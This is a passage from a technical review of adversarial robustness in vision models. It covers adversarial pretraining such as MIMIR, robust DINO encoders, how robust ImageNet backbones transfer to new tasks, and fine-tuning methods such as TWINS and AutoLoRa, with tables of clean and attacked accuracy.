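where x_re is the reconstruction, z the encoder's features, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much z reveals about the attacked input. The reconstruction error already rewards features that preserve the clean image, so Xu and colleagues expect the penalty to remove mainly information about the perturbation δ. Their argument splits I into a part about x and a part about δ, which assumes that the two are independent. An attack computes δ from x, so the argument motivates the penalty but doesn't prove that it works.

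Pretraining lasts 800 epochs with one attack step. The encoder processes a quarter of the patches, so, ignoring the decoder, pretraining takes less than half the compute of the 300 epochs of supervised adversarial fine-tuning that follow.

The table shows how the stages contributed for a ViT-S on ImageNet, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255.

| Pretraining | Adversarial fine-tuning with labels | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
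|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 epochs, PGD-1 | 66.0 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary training with labels | 100 epochs, PGD-1 | 67.0 | 33.7 |
| MAE, no attack | 100 epochs, PGD-1 | 70.0 | 35.6 |
| MIMIR | 100 epochs, PGD-1 | 71.0 | 37.2 |
| MIMIR | 100 epochs, APGD-2 | 68.8 | 42.9 |
| MIMIR | 300 epochs, APGD-2 | 71.0 | 46.1 |

Pretraining with MIMIR added 5.8 points over no pretraining, but ordinary MAE pretraining alone added 4.2. Stronger and longer fine-tuning with labels then added another 8.9 points.

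MIMIR's advantage over supervised recipes also depends on the architecture. Its plain ViT-B reached 54.3%, four points above Singh and colleagues' plain ViT-B. However, Rebuffi and colleagues' ViT-B, which had no pretraining and doesn't appear in Xu and colleagues' comparison, reached 53.5%. With a convolutional stem, MIMIR's best ViT-B narrowly beat Singh and colleagues' (55.1% to 54.7%), and its Swin-B was slightly worse than Liu and colleagues' (55.9% to 56.2%).

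*AEMIM* (2024) also adds adversarial examples to masked-image pretraining, but then fine-tunes on clean images only. With perturbations of up to 0.002, only about half of one colour level, its ImageNet model had 16.0% accuracy under one of the stronger attacks tested, compared with 11.9% for MAE. Adversarially trained models did better. This kind of pretraining leaves little robustness without adversarial fine-tuning.

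### DINO-type encoders

DINO trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network on another view of the same image. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. DINO's successor, DINOv2, trains on a larger scale and is a popular backbone for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Neither is adversarially robust. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) reports that DINOv2 ViT-B with a linear probe classified 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under PGD-20 at 8/255.

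Kowalczuk and colleagues then applied DeACL's robust stage to a DINO ViT-B/16, using ImageNet images, and tested it with two kinds of attack. An embedding attack moves the encoder's output as far as possible without using the downstream task. A task attack uses the full model, including the classifier or segmentation layer. All the attacks in the table use a perturbation limit of 8/255. Segmentation scores are mean intersection over union, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect.

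| Task for the DeACL-trained encoder | Clean | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL-10, accuracy | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| PASCAL VOC segmentation, overlap | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The embedding attack made the encoder look robust when it was not. A plausible reason is that the largest move in feature space doesn't always cross the boundary between two classes, even when a smaller move in another direction would. Results from embedding attacks alone are therefore weak evidence of safety in use.

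Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the failure to a change of data. Zhang and colleagues had pretrained, fine-tuned and tested on CIFAR-10, while the DINO encoder was trained on ImageNet and tested on other datasets. STL-10 was the only dataset with a real gain, and its images come from ImageNet, which fits this explanation. The perturbation budget was also twice the 4/255 usually used for ImageNet models, so the encoder might have done better at the smaller budget.

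Later work on DINOv2 has mostly looked for alternatives to adversarially training the whole encoder. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) trains a few extra tokens on only 1,600 ImageNet images. It focuses on attacks on the features, which the DeACL-trained DINO also resisted. *Dithering Defense* (2026) instead dithers the input, which reduces the number of colour levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. It is meant for systems whose frozen encoder is hard to retrain. No published work seems to have adversarially pretrained a DINO-type encoder at DINOv2's scale.

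### What labels still add

With a linear probe on CIFAR-10, labels improve clean accuracy but barely improve robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, they improve both. Supervised adversarial training reached 59.0% on clean images and 23.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while DynACL++ reached 52.3% and 20.1%.

Label-free adversarial training does better than supervised adversarial training when labels are scarce. On STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones, the label-free method DynACL++ reached 47.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. Supervised adversarial training reached 29.2%, probably because it couldn't use the unlabelled images.

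Luo and colleagues also measured how much a few labels help. Following a procedure from Jiang and colleagues, they pretrained a network without labels, trained it on the few labelled images, used it to label the rest, and then trained adversarially on everything. With 500 CIFAR-10 labels, 1% of the total, DynACL++ reached 47.0% under AutoAttack and 76.8% on clean images. With 5,000 labels it reached 48.6% and 78.3%, and adversarial full fine-tuning with all 50,000 reached 50.3% and 81.9%. The other 99% of the labels added about 3 points of robust accuracy and about 5 of clean accuracy.

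No comparable measurement seems to exist for ImageNet, where the strongest results all use labels in adversarial training.

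## Do robust backbones do better on ordinary downstream tasks?

In 2020, two groups reported that robust ImageNet networks often transferred better than ordinary ones. Earlier results had suggested otherwise, since adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet, and Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019) had found that ordinary networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also transfer better to other tasks. The large gains from robust networks come mostly from low-resolution images and from backbones with frozen weights.

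### Twelve classification tasks

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each both normally and with PGD-3 at nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. ResNet-50's clean ImageNet accuracy was 75.8% with normal training and 62.8% at ε = 3, the usual ℓ2 budget.

They then adapted every network to 12 classification datasets, using only clean images, with both a linear probe and full fine-tuning. For each dataset, they compared the best robust network with the best ordinary one. There were nine times as many robust candidates, so they picked the winners with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another.

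The table gives the robust network's clean accuracy minus the ordinary network's, in percentage points. The first two columns compare the best robust network with the best ordinary one. The last two compare a ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 with an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Linear probe, best networks | Full fine-tuning, best networks | Linear probe, ResNet-50, ε = 3 | Same, images first shrunk to 32 × 32 |
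|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +5.7 | +0.1 | +2.1 | +12.7 |
| Birdsnap | +2.4 | +0.5 | −11.3 | +9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | +14.2 | +1.0 | +15.2 | +15.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | +21.1 | +3.0 | +21.5 | +21.5 |
| Caltech-101 | +2.5 | +0.8 | −1.5 | +22.3 |
| Caltech-256 | +2.3 | +1.4 | −6.8 | +17.1 |
| Cars | +6.8 | 0.0 | −4.2 | +11.0 |
| Textures (DTD) | +0.1 | +0.9 | −8.6 | +2.6 |
| Flowers | +0.2 | −0.2 | −4.8 | +11.7 |
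| Food | +3.6 | +0.5 | −6.6 | +10.0 |
| Pets | +0.2 | −0.1 | −8.4 | +15.5 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | +2.8 | +1.1 | −5.4 | +10.3 |

With a linear probe, the best robust network led by 5.2 points on average, but by only 2.7 without the two CIFAR datasets. Full fine-tuning cut the average lead to 0.8 points, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of the 12 datasets.

Salman and colleagues also used ResNet-50 weights as the starting point for object detection (drawing a box around each object) and instance segmentation (outlining each object), training on the PASCAL VOC and Microsoft COCO datasets. The best robust weights beat their ordinary weights on every task. On COCO detection, however, a slightly different set of ordinary ResNet-50 weights, for which the software's default settings had been tuned, scored 0.07 higher in average precision than the best robust weights. On VOC,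 they compared 12 robust networks with one ordinary network, so part of the robust networks' lead there may come from having more candidates.

### An odd result in the widest network

Salman and colleagues found that robust networks kept improving as they got wider, while ordinary ones stopped improving or got worse. On CIFAR-100, the linear-probe accuracy of robust networks trained at ε = 3 was 79.4% for ResNet-50, 80.6% at twice the width and 81.1% at four times the width. Ordinary networks of the same widths reached 57.9%, 60.1% and 57.7%.

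The individual results for the widest network suggest that robustness isn't the only cause. Its linear-probe accuracy was 79.8% on CIFAR-10 and 65.0% on Food after ordinary training, and 89.9% and 69.3% after training at ε = 0.01. Spread evenly over an image, an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 changes each colour value by less than a hundredth of one level. The three smaller networks showed no consistent jump at this budget. Some other difference between the widest network's ordinary and robust training runs is a more likely cause than such a small perturbation.

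Leaving out the widest network reduces the average linear-probe lead on the ten datasets other than CIFAR from about 2.6 points to about 0.8, according to the same tables. The lead stays at about 14 points on CIFAR-10 and about 20 on CIFAR-100.

### Budget and image resolution

At ε = 3, the robust ResNet-50 did worse than the ordinary one on nine of the 12 datasets. The best ε was 1 to 3 for the CIFAR datasets and about a tenth of that for most others. So the robust backbones that did best on birds or food were trained against very small perturbations, and they probably offer little protection against attacks of the usual size.

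Salman and colleagues think the best perturbation budget ε depends on how fine the details are that separate the classes. In their example, the class depends on a single pixel, which is 0 for one class and δ for the other. An ordinary network can separate the classes however small δ is, but one trained to ignore changes of size ε can't if δ is smaller than ε. Many bird species differ only in small markings, so training with a large budget would teach the network to ignore the markings it needs to tell them apart.

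To test this idea, they shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and enlarged them again. The ε = 3 network then won on every dataset because it lost less accuracy than the ordinary network. On Food, the ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 65.5% to 36.5%, and the robust one fell from 58.9% to 46.5%. With full fine-tuning, both reached 75.8% on the shrunken Food images, so the ordinary network can learn to cope with blur when its weights can be updated.

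CIFAR images have to be enlarged sevenfold for a network that expects 224-pixel inputs, which blurs them. The large gains on CIFAR therefore probably reflect tolerance of blur more than generally better features.

ImageNet accuracy still matters for transfer among equally robust networks. Salman and colleagues trained six other convolutional architectures at ε = 3 and fully fine-tuned them. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41% to 66% and explained 97% of the variance in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% for the ordinary versions. They take this to mean that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately, and that adversarial training increases robustness but lowers accuracy. All six robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts on CIFAR-10 but did worse on Pets and Caltech-256.

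### Transfer with few images

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, studied transfer to tasks with little data. They fine-tuned ResNet-50s on random subsets of 100 to 25,600 images from six datasets, retraining only the last layer plus zero, one, three or nine convolutional blocks. They ran each setting with 10 to 20 random seeds.

The network trained at ℓ2 ε = 3 beat the ordinary one on all six datasets and learned in fewer epochs. Its gains were larger when there were fewer images. With 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the gain was about five points. The gains were largest on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), which look least like ImageNet. All six datasets have low-resolution images that had to be enlarged, and Salman and colleagues also found the largest gains on this kind of data. The experiments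 don't show whether robust backbones also help on small sets of sharp photographs, such as a few hundred pictures of birds.

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) found the opposite on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Utrera and colleagues point to the type of attack as the reason, because their ℓ2 network transferred better than their two ℓ∞ networks. But Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50s against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, and these beat the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 by 15 points with a linear probe and by 0.8 points after full fine-tuning. The type of attack therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

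### Texture, shape and human perception

One proposed explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on texture and more on shape, which carries over better to new images. Utrera and colleagues tested this on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted in the style of paintings so that texture is misleading but shape remains. Without further training, the robust network classified 20.1% of the images correctly and the ordinary one 11.4%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 64.2% and 36.1%.

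Ignoring texture doesn't seem to be enough to match how well robust networks transfer. Salman and colleagues compared robust networks with networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which learn to ignore texture without adversarial training. The robust networks transferred better on every dataset they tried.

A related explanation is that robust features are closer to what people see. Utrera and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a given prediction. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the most influential training image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the ordinary one. This gap is much larger than the five-point difference in accuracy. It fits the explanation but doesn't show that more human-like features cause better transfer.

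### Adversarial training as a regulariser

A regulariser, such as weight decay, restricts the functions that a network can learn. In *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a simple linear model to show how adversarial training can act as a regulariser and improve transfer.

In their model there are many source tasks, each with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. An image in task t is yμ_t plus noise, where μ_t is the direction that separates the classes. All the μ_t lie in one small subspace, and a good representation recovers that subspace. The method learns a direction β_t for each task and then finds the subspace that best fits all the β_t. With an ℓ2 attack, the loss for task t is

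$$-\langle\beta_t,m_t\rangle+\varepsilon\|\beta_t\|_2,\qquad \|\beta_t\|_2\le 1,$$

where m_t is the average of y times the image over the training set. If m_t is shorter than ε, the loss is smallest at β_t = 0, and the task drops out. If m_t is longer than ε, the best β_t is the unit vector along m_t, exactly as without an attack. A well-chosen ε therefore removes the tasks with a weak, noisy signal and builds the representation from the clear ones.

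Under an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty is ε times the ℓ1 norm of β_t, which sets small entries of β_t to zero. This helps when only a few input values matter. Deng and colleagues prove that adversarial training brings no gain when all tasks have equally strong signals and no such sparsity. The theory covers linear networks and many separate source tasks, so it applies only loosely to a ResNet trained on ImageNet.

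Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, go further and argue that robustness itself is beside the point. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images, and an attack can step outside it. In principle, a network could be fragile outside that region and still transfer perfectly within it. They prove the bound

$$\text{loss on the new task}\;\le\;\text{loss on the source task}+d_{\mathcal F}.$$

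Here d_F is the largest difference between the two losses that any feature extractor in the permitted class F could produce, with the best final layer for each task. A stronger regulariser shrinks F, and with it d_F, but can raise the source loss. Moderate regularisation should therefore work best, which is consistent with small budgets performing best on most of Salman and colleagues' datasets.

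In experiments mostly with ResNet-18, they varied the regulariser directly. When they increased the norm of the last layer, which keeps the features small, transfer improved and robustness fell, with a correlation of about −0.9. Training on ImageNet images that had been blurred, or shrunk and then enlarged, also improved transfer to CIFAR-10 while lowering robustness. This supports the idea that the CIFAR gains come largely from tolerance of blur.

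Xu and colleagues measured transfer mainly by subtracting accuracy on the source task from accuracy on the new task and comparing the result with an ordinary network's. That score rises when source accuracy falls, even if accuracy on the new task doesn't improve. They report higher absolute accuracy than both ordinary and adversarially trained networks only in some cases.

Other results point toward regularisation. Utrera and colleagues found that training on random Gaussian noise improved transfer on all six datasets, though less than PGD training with the same ℓ2 limit. Training with one PGD step did almost as well as training with 20. *HybridAugment++* (2023) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered frequencies, but without adversarial training, fine-tuned better than an ordinary one on most classification tasks. Adversarial training seems to help more than random noise,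 but part of the gain is available without it.

### Against CLIP and DINO

All the backbones in the 2020 studies are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and ordinary backbones have improved since. With a linear probe on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues' best robust network reached 95.5% and their best ordinary one reached 81.3%. The ordinary DINOv2 ViT-B that Kowalczuk and colleagues tested reached 98%. A more useful comparison today is between a modern backbone and a robust version of the same network.

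Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared robust versions of several CLIP encoders and DINO with the originals. They fine-tuned the encoders adversarially on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, using either TeCoA, which needs class labels, or FARE, which doesn't. They then tested the encoders on NIGHTS, a set of high-resolution synthetic images for which people judged which of two pictures looks more like a third. The encoder's answer is the picture whose embedding is more similar to the third's.

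CLIP's ViT-B/16 agreed with people in 85.1% of cases before adversarial fine-tuning, 90.6% after FARE and 91.9% after TeCoA. DINO's agreement rose only from 90.2% to 90.9%. Tolerance of low resolution can't explain these gains, and this test measures agreement with human perception more directly than influence functions do. The gains shrank when Croce and colleagues trained the encoders further on human judgments from NIGHTS. The ordinary ViT-B/16 then reached 94.5%, FARE 95.7% and TeCoA 94.6%, while an ordinary ConvNeXt-B slightly beat both of its robust versions.

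The advantage doesn't extend to every use of the embedding. Croce and colleagues also detected pornographic images by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. When the images were unperturbed, ordinary CLIP with a ConvNeXt-B encoder recognized 91.6% of the pornographic ones, the FARE version 92.2% and the TeCoA version 79.0%. In zero-shot classification of unperturbed images, both kinds of robust CLIP were less accurate than the original.

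## How much robustness survives transfer to a new task?

How much robustness a robust backbone passes on to a new task depends mainly on how the user adapts it. A linear probe on frozen weights keeps part of the robustness, while ordinary full fine-tuning usually destroys most of it. Adversarial full fine-tuning gives the most robust networks when there is enough training data, but the user has to generate attacks for every new task. An adapted network can be highly accurate on clean images of the new task and still be vulnerable to attacks.

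### Frozen features

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* directly tests transfer with a Wide-ResNet trained adversarially on CIFAR-100 at ℓ∞ 8/255. With this backbone frozen, a linear classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 72.1% clean accuracy and 17.7% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. With an ordinary backbone, the figures were 83.1% and 0%. Some robustness therefore transferred without any adversarial examples from the new task, although adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 45.8% robust accuracy.

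More robustness transfers between similar tasks. In another experiment, the backbone was trained on 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. With a new linear classifier, its robust accuracy was 25.2% on those classes and 15.9% on the other 50.

### A guarantee for linear probes

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a condition under which a linear probe can't be fooled. Let g(x) be the features of image x. The classifier gives class j the score f_j = W_j · g(x), where W_j is a list of weights, and predicts the class y with the highest score. The margin over a rival class j is f_y − f_j. An attack δ changes this margin by

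$$(W_y-W_j)\cdot\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big).$$

A product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The margin can therefore change by at most the length of the weight difference times the distance the features move. The prediction holds if, for every permitted δ,

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;<\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y-f_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

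Suppose the margin of "dog" over "cat" is 0.5, the weight difference has length 2, and no permitted attack moves the features by more than 0.2. The margin can then fall by at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the label stays "dog". If the features could move by 0.3, the margin might fall by as much as 0.6, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The label might still stay "dog", because the features may move in a direction that hardly affects the margin.

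Nern and colleagues checked the condition on two robust backbones from RobustBench, testing the CIFAR-100 backbone at ℓ∞ 8/255 and the ImageNet backbone at only 1/255. In the table, "feature shift" is how far, on average, the strongest attack they found moved the features. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20.

| Backbone | New task | Feature shift | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Images meeting the condition (%) |
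|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.11 | 84.0 | 56.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (landscapes and buildings) | 1.05 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92 | 16 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 56.2 |

Every image that met the condition resisted the attack, as the theorem requires, but many other images resisted it too. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 backbone, about a third of the images that resisted PGD-20 met the condition. The exact shares are a little uncertain, because an appendix to the paper repeats the measurement for that backbone and gives 11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1%.

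The proof also needs the largest possible feature shift, which Nern and colleagues could only estimate with PGD. A stronger attack might find a larger shift, so an image that passes the check is very likely robust but not provably so. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers on a frozen backbone.

The feature shift is still useful because a user can measure it without labels, before training anything. The ImageNet backbone's features moved by 1.27 on average on ImageNet, 2.75 on Intel Image, and 15.7 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy collapsed on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where the shift was large, but clean accuracy stayed near 90% and so did not reveal the loss. Shifts can only be compared within one backbone, because each network's features have their own scale.

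Enlarging small images caused part of the loss of robustness. When Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128 by 128 pixels instead of 256 by 256, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. The feature shift fell only from 15.7 to 12.7, so it can warn of lost robustness but predicts the amount only roughly.

A second theorem bounds how much an attack can raise the average loss. For cross-entropy, the increase is at most twice the length of the longest weight vector W_j times the average feature shift (plus a sampling error when the bound is extended to unseen images). The bound is loose. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 backbone, it allows an increase of about 8.6, but the attack raised the loss by only 0.74. Penalizing large classifier weights lowered the actual increase to 0.46. This doesn't necessarily mean that the attack changed fewer predictions,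 since shrinking all the weights by the same factor changes the loss but none of the predictions.

The theorems don't cover classifiers with several layers, but *Adversarially robust transfer learning* tested them on frozen ImageNet backbones. With a robust backbone, adding up to five layers did not reduce robustness. With an ordinary backbone, adding five layers raised CIFAR-100 accuracy under PGD from 0% to 6.6%, but this gain was an artifact. Accuracy was 0% under the CW attack, whose loss doesn't flatten out when the network is very confident.

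### Ordinary full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning on clean images gives much higher clean accuracy than a linear probe. When the CIFAR-100 backbone of Nern and colleagues was transferred to CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2% but reduced robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%. The table compares robust accuracy for three ways of adapting the same backbones, all on clean images. The method in the last column trains the linear classifier alone and then all the weights, which is meant to disturb the pretrained features less.

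| Backbone and attack budget | New task | Linear probe (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | Probe, then fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2 | 40 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 56.8 | 7.5 | 27.1 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 38.4 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 63.5 | 73.9 |
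| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 85.3 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

The ImageNet backbone did better after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Its frozen features were very unstable on these enlarged images, so they had little robustness to lose, and fine-tuning could adapt them to the new data. The attack on these networks also had only an eighth of the budget. Without an ordinary ImageNet backbone for comparison, it's unclear how much of the 38.4% on CIFAR-10 comes from robust pretraining.

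Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found a related loss of robustness to image corruption. They used 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Unlike adversarial attacks, these are applied without regard to the network. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, two ResNet-50s that had learned to resist corruption on ImageNet kept a smaller share of their accuracy under corruption than an ordinary ResNet-50. The result shows that fine-tuning can erase an advantage learned in pretraining, but it doesn't measure adversarial robustness.

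### Why the weights drift

Ordinary fine-tuning computes its loss only on clean images, so it does not penalize features that an attacker can easily change. Many useful patterns in images are fragile, and updates that lower the clean loss can make the model rely on them.

Fragile patterns can be useful, even in a simple model. Suppose an image has d weak features, each equal to ηy plus independent random noise of variance 1, where the label y is 1 or −1. If η is small, a single feature is almost useless. But the average of all d features is ηy plus noise with a standard deviation of only 1/√d, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99% of the time once η reaches 2.33/√d. With 10,000 features, that is about 0.023. An attacker who shifts every feature by 2η, about 0.047, toward the opposite class reduces accuracy to about 1%.

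Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, apply this model to fine-tuning. They argue that updating more weights lets a network use more weak features, so each one can be weaker and easier to attack. Their formula treats the noise reaching the updated weights as independent of the noise reaching the original ones, although both sets of weights multiply the same features. If every weight doubles, the formula gives a higher accuracy even though the network's predictions stay the same. The basic model still explains why clean accuracy and robustness can diverge, but not how much a given fine-tuning method reduces robustness.

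Their experiments fit the drift explanation better than the formula does. They fine-tuned an ordinary ViT-B on Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, and tracked its robust accuracy under 15-step PGD at 1/255. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% in the first 400 updates, while the network was learning the new classes, and then fell to about 10%. This network had no adversarial pretraining to forget, so the experiment shows that clean training can remove robustness late in fine-tuning but doesn't measure how fast a robust backbone loses it.

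*Adversarially robust transfer learning* tested where a robust network loses its robustness by resetting the last few of a Wide-ResNet's 17 blocks and retraining them on clean images from the original dataset. Robust accuracy didn't fall when only the end of the network was retrained, but it dropped suddenly once retraining reached further back. Yamada and Otani found that corruption-resistant networks fine-tuned with lower learning rates lost a smaller share of their performance under corruption, but also did worse on clean images.

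### Keeping the features close to the original

If drift is the problem, the loss can penalize it. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* adapts a method called Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2$$

Here g₀ is the robust backbone before fine-tuning and g is the current one. Only the linear classifier changes during the first half of training. After that, all the weights change except those of the batch normalization layers. The table shows results for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, with PGD-20 at 8/255.

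| λ | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.001 | 86.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.0025 | 81.9 | 15.4 |
| 0.005 | 79.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 73.4 | 18.6 |
| Frozen backbone | 72.1 | 17.7 |

With almost no penalty, fine-tuning removed nearly all the robustness. At λ = 0.005, the network was as robust as the frozen one, and its clean accuracy was 7.3 points higher. The penalty kept the features stable under attack even though it applies only to clean images. It requires no attack during training, and one pass through the original backbone is enough to store g₀(x) for every image. These runs used no augmentation because every new crop would need its own stored features.

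The penalty keeps the linear probe's robustness but adds hardly any. The resulting model reaches 17.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below the 45.8% from direct adversarial training.

### Adversarial full fine-tuning

Adversarially fine-tuning the whole network adds robustness on the new task instead of only preserving what the backbone has. With this method, robust starting weights matter most when the new dataset is small or its classes are hard to tell apart. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) took the ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255 and fine-tuned it with PGD-10 at 8/255. On CUB-200, which has about 6,000 training photographs of 200 bird species, it reached 26.6% accuracy under PGD-10. The same training reached 19.7% when it started from an ordinary ImageNet network and 3.7% when it started from random weights.

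Plain adversarial fine-tuning can still lose part of what the backbone learned. TWINS tries to prevent this through batch normalization. It runs two copies of the network that share all their weights except those in the batch normalization layers. One copy normalizes its features with the means and standard deviations stored from robust pretraining, and the other uses those of the current batch. Half of each adversarial batch goes through each copy, so the extra compute is negligible, and training minimizes

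$$L_{\text{new statistics}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{pretraining statistics}}.$$

After training, the user keeps only the copy with the new statistics. The table compares TWINS with plain adversarial fine-tuning. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255.

| New task | Plain: clean (%) | Plain: AutoAttack (%) | TWINS: clean (%) | TWINS: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 48.5 | 91.2 | 49.8 |
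| CIFAR-100 | 69.5 | 23.5 | 70.7 | 26.7 |
| Caltech-256 | 75.9 | 43.9 | 76.9 | 43.7 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 65.7 | 22.8 | 68.1 | 22.3 |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.1 | 12.3 | 65.0 | 14.4 |

TWINS raised clean accuracy on all five datasets, by 2.2 points on average. It raised robust accuracy on three of them, and the average gain over all five was 1.2 points. On CUB-200, its robust accuracy was 2.6 points higher under PGD-10 but 0.5 points lower under AutoAttack. Hyperparameters matter about as much as the method. When Liu and colleagues varied only the weight decay, the robust accuracy of plain adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 ranged from 44.7% to 48.5%.

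The pretraining statistics explain part of the gain, because replacing them with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 lowered the results, though this version still sometimes beat plain adversarial fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to larger, steadier gradients, which let the network move away from its starting weights faster and overfit less. Staying close to the robust starting weights therefore isn't always the right goal when the network also trains on adversarial examples from the new task. In the same setting, an LwF penalty on adversarial images didn't improve clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it lowered robust accuracy on Caltech-256. Liu and colleagues suspect that the penalty hindered learning of the new task.

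A larger perturbation budget in pretraining helped robust transfer. On CIFAR-100, raising the budget from 1/255 to 8/255 increased the AutoAttack accuracy of plain adversarial fine-tuning from 24.8% to 27.7% and its clean accuracy from 65.5% to 69.9%. For clean transfer, small budgets had worked best on most datasets.

Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, blame a different conflict. Many fine-tuning methods train the same weights on a clean loss and an adversarial loss, and the gradients of the two often point in nearly unrelated or even opposite directions. AutoLoRa sends clean images through a side branch, a small LoRA addition to the backbone with less than 5% as many parameters. The adversarial images update the backbone itself:

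$$\lambda_1 L\big(f_{\text{LoRA}}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta),f_{\text{LoRA}}(x)\big)$$

KL measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The last term trains the backbone to match, on attacked images, the side branch's predictions on clean ones. As the branch becomes more accurate on clean training images, λ₁ falls and λ₂ rises. The learning rate halves when robust accuracy on validation images stalls, a rule borrowed from APGD. After training, the user discards the branch. Xu and colleagues report consistently higher robust accuracy than TWINS, without the search for settings on each task that TWINS needed.

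Adversarial fine-tuning isn't always worth the extra compute. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* compared it with a linear probe on a frozen robust ImageNet backbone, using small subsets of CIFAR-100. With very few images per class, the probe had higher clean and robust accuracy and used about a third of the compute. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust, but the probe still had higher clean accuracy.

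Recent methods try to avoid repeating adversarial training for every task. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an adversarially trained auto-encoder that cleans each image before it reaches a frozen backbone. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) combines several encoders, including one tuned only on clean images, and relies on the more confident ones for each input. Its single adversarial tuning run is meant to serve every downstream task. Both designs add parts that an attacker can target, so tests need to attack the whole system, as the adapted attacks on MeanSparse did.

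### Detection and segmentation

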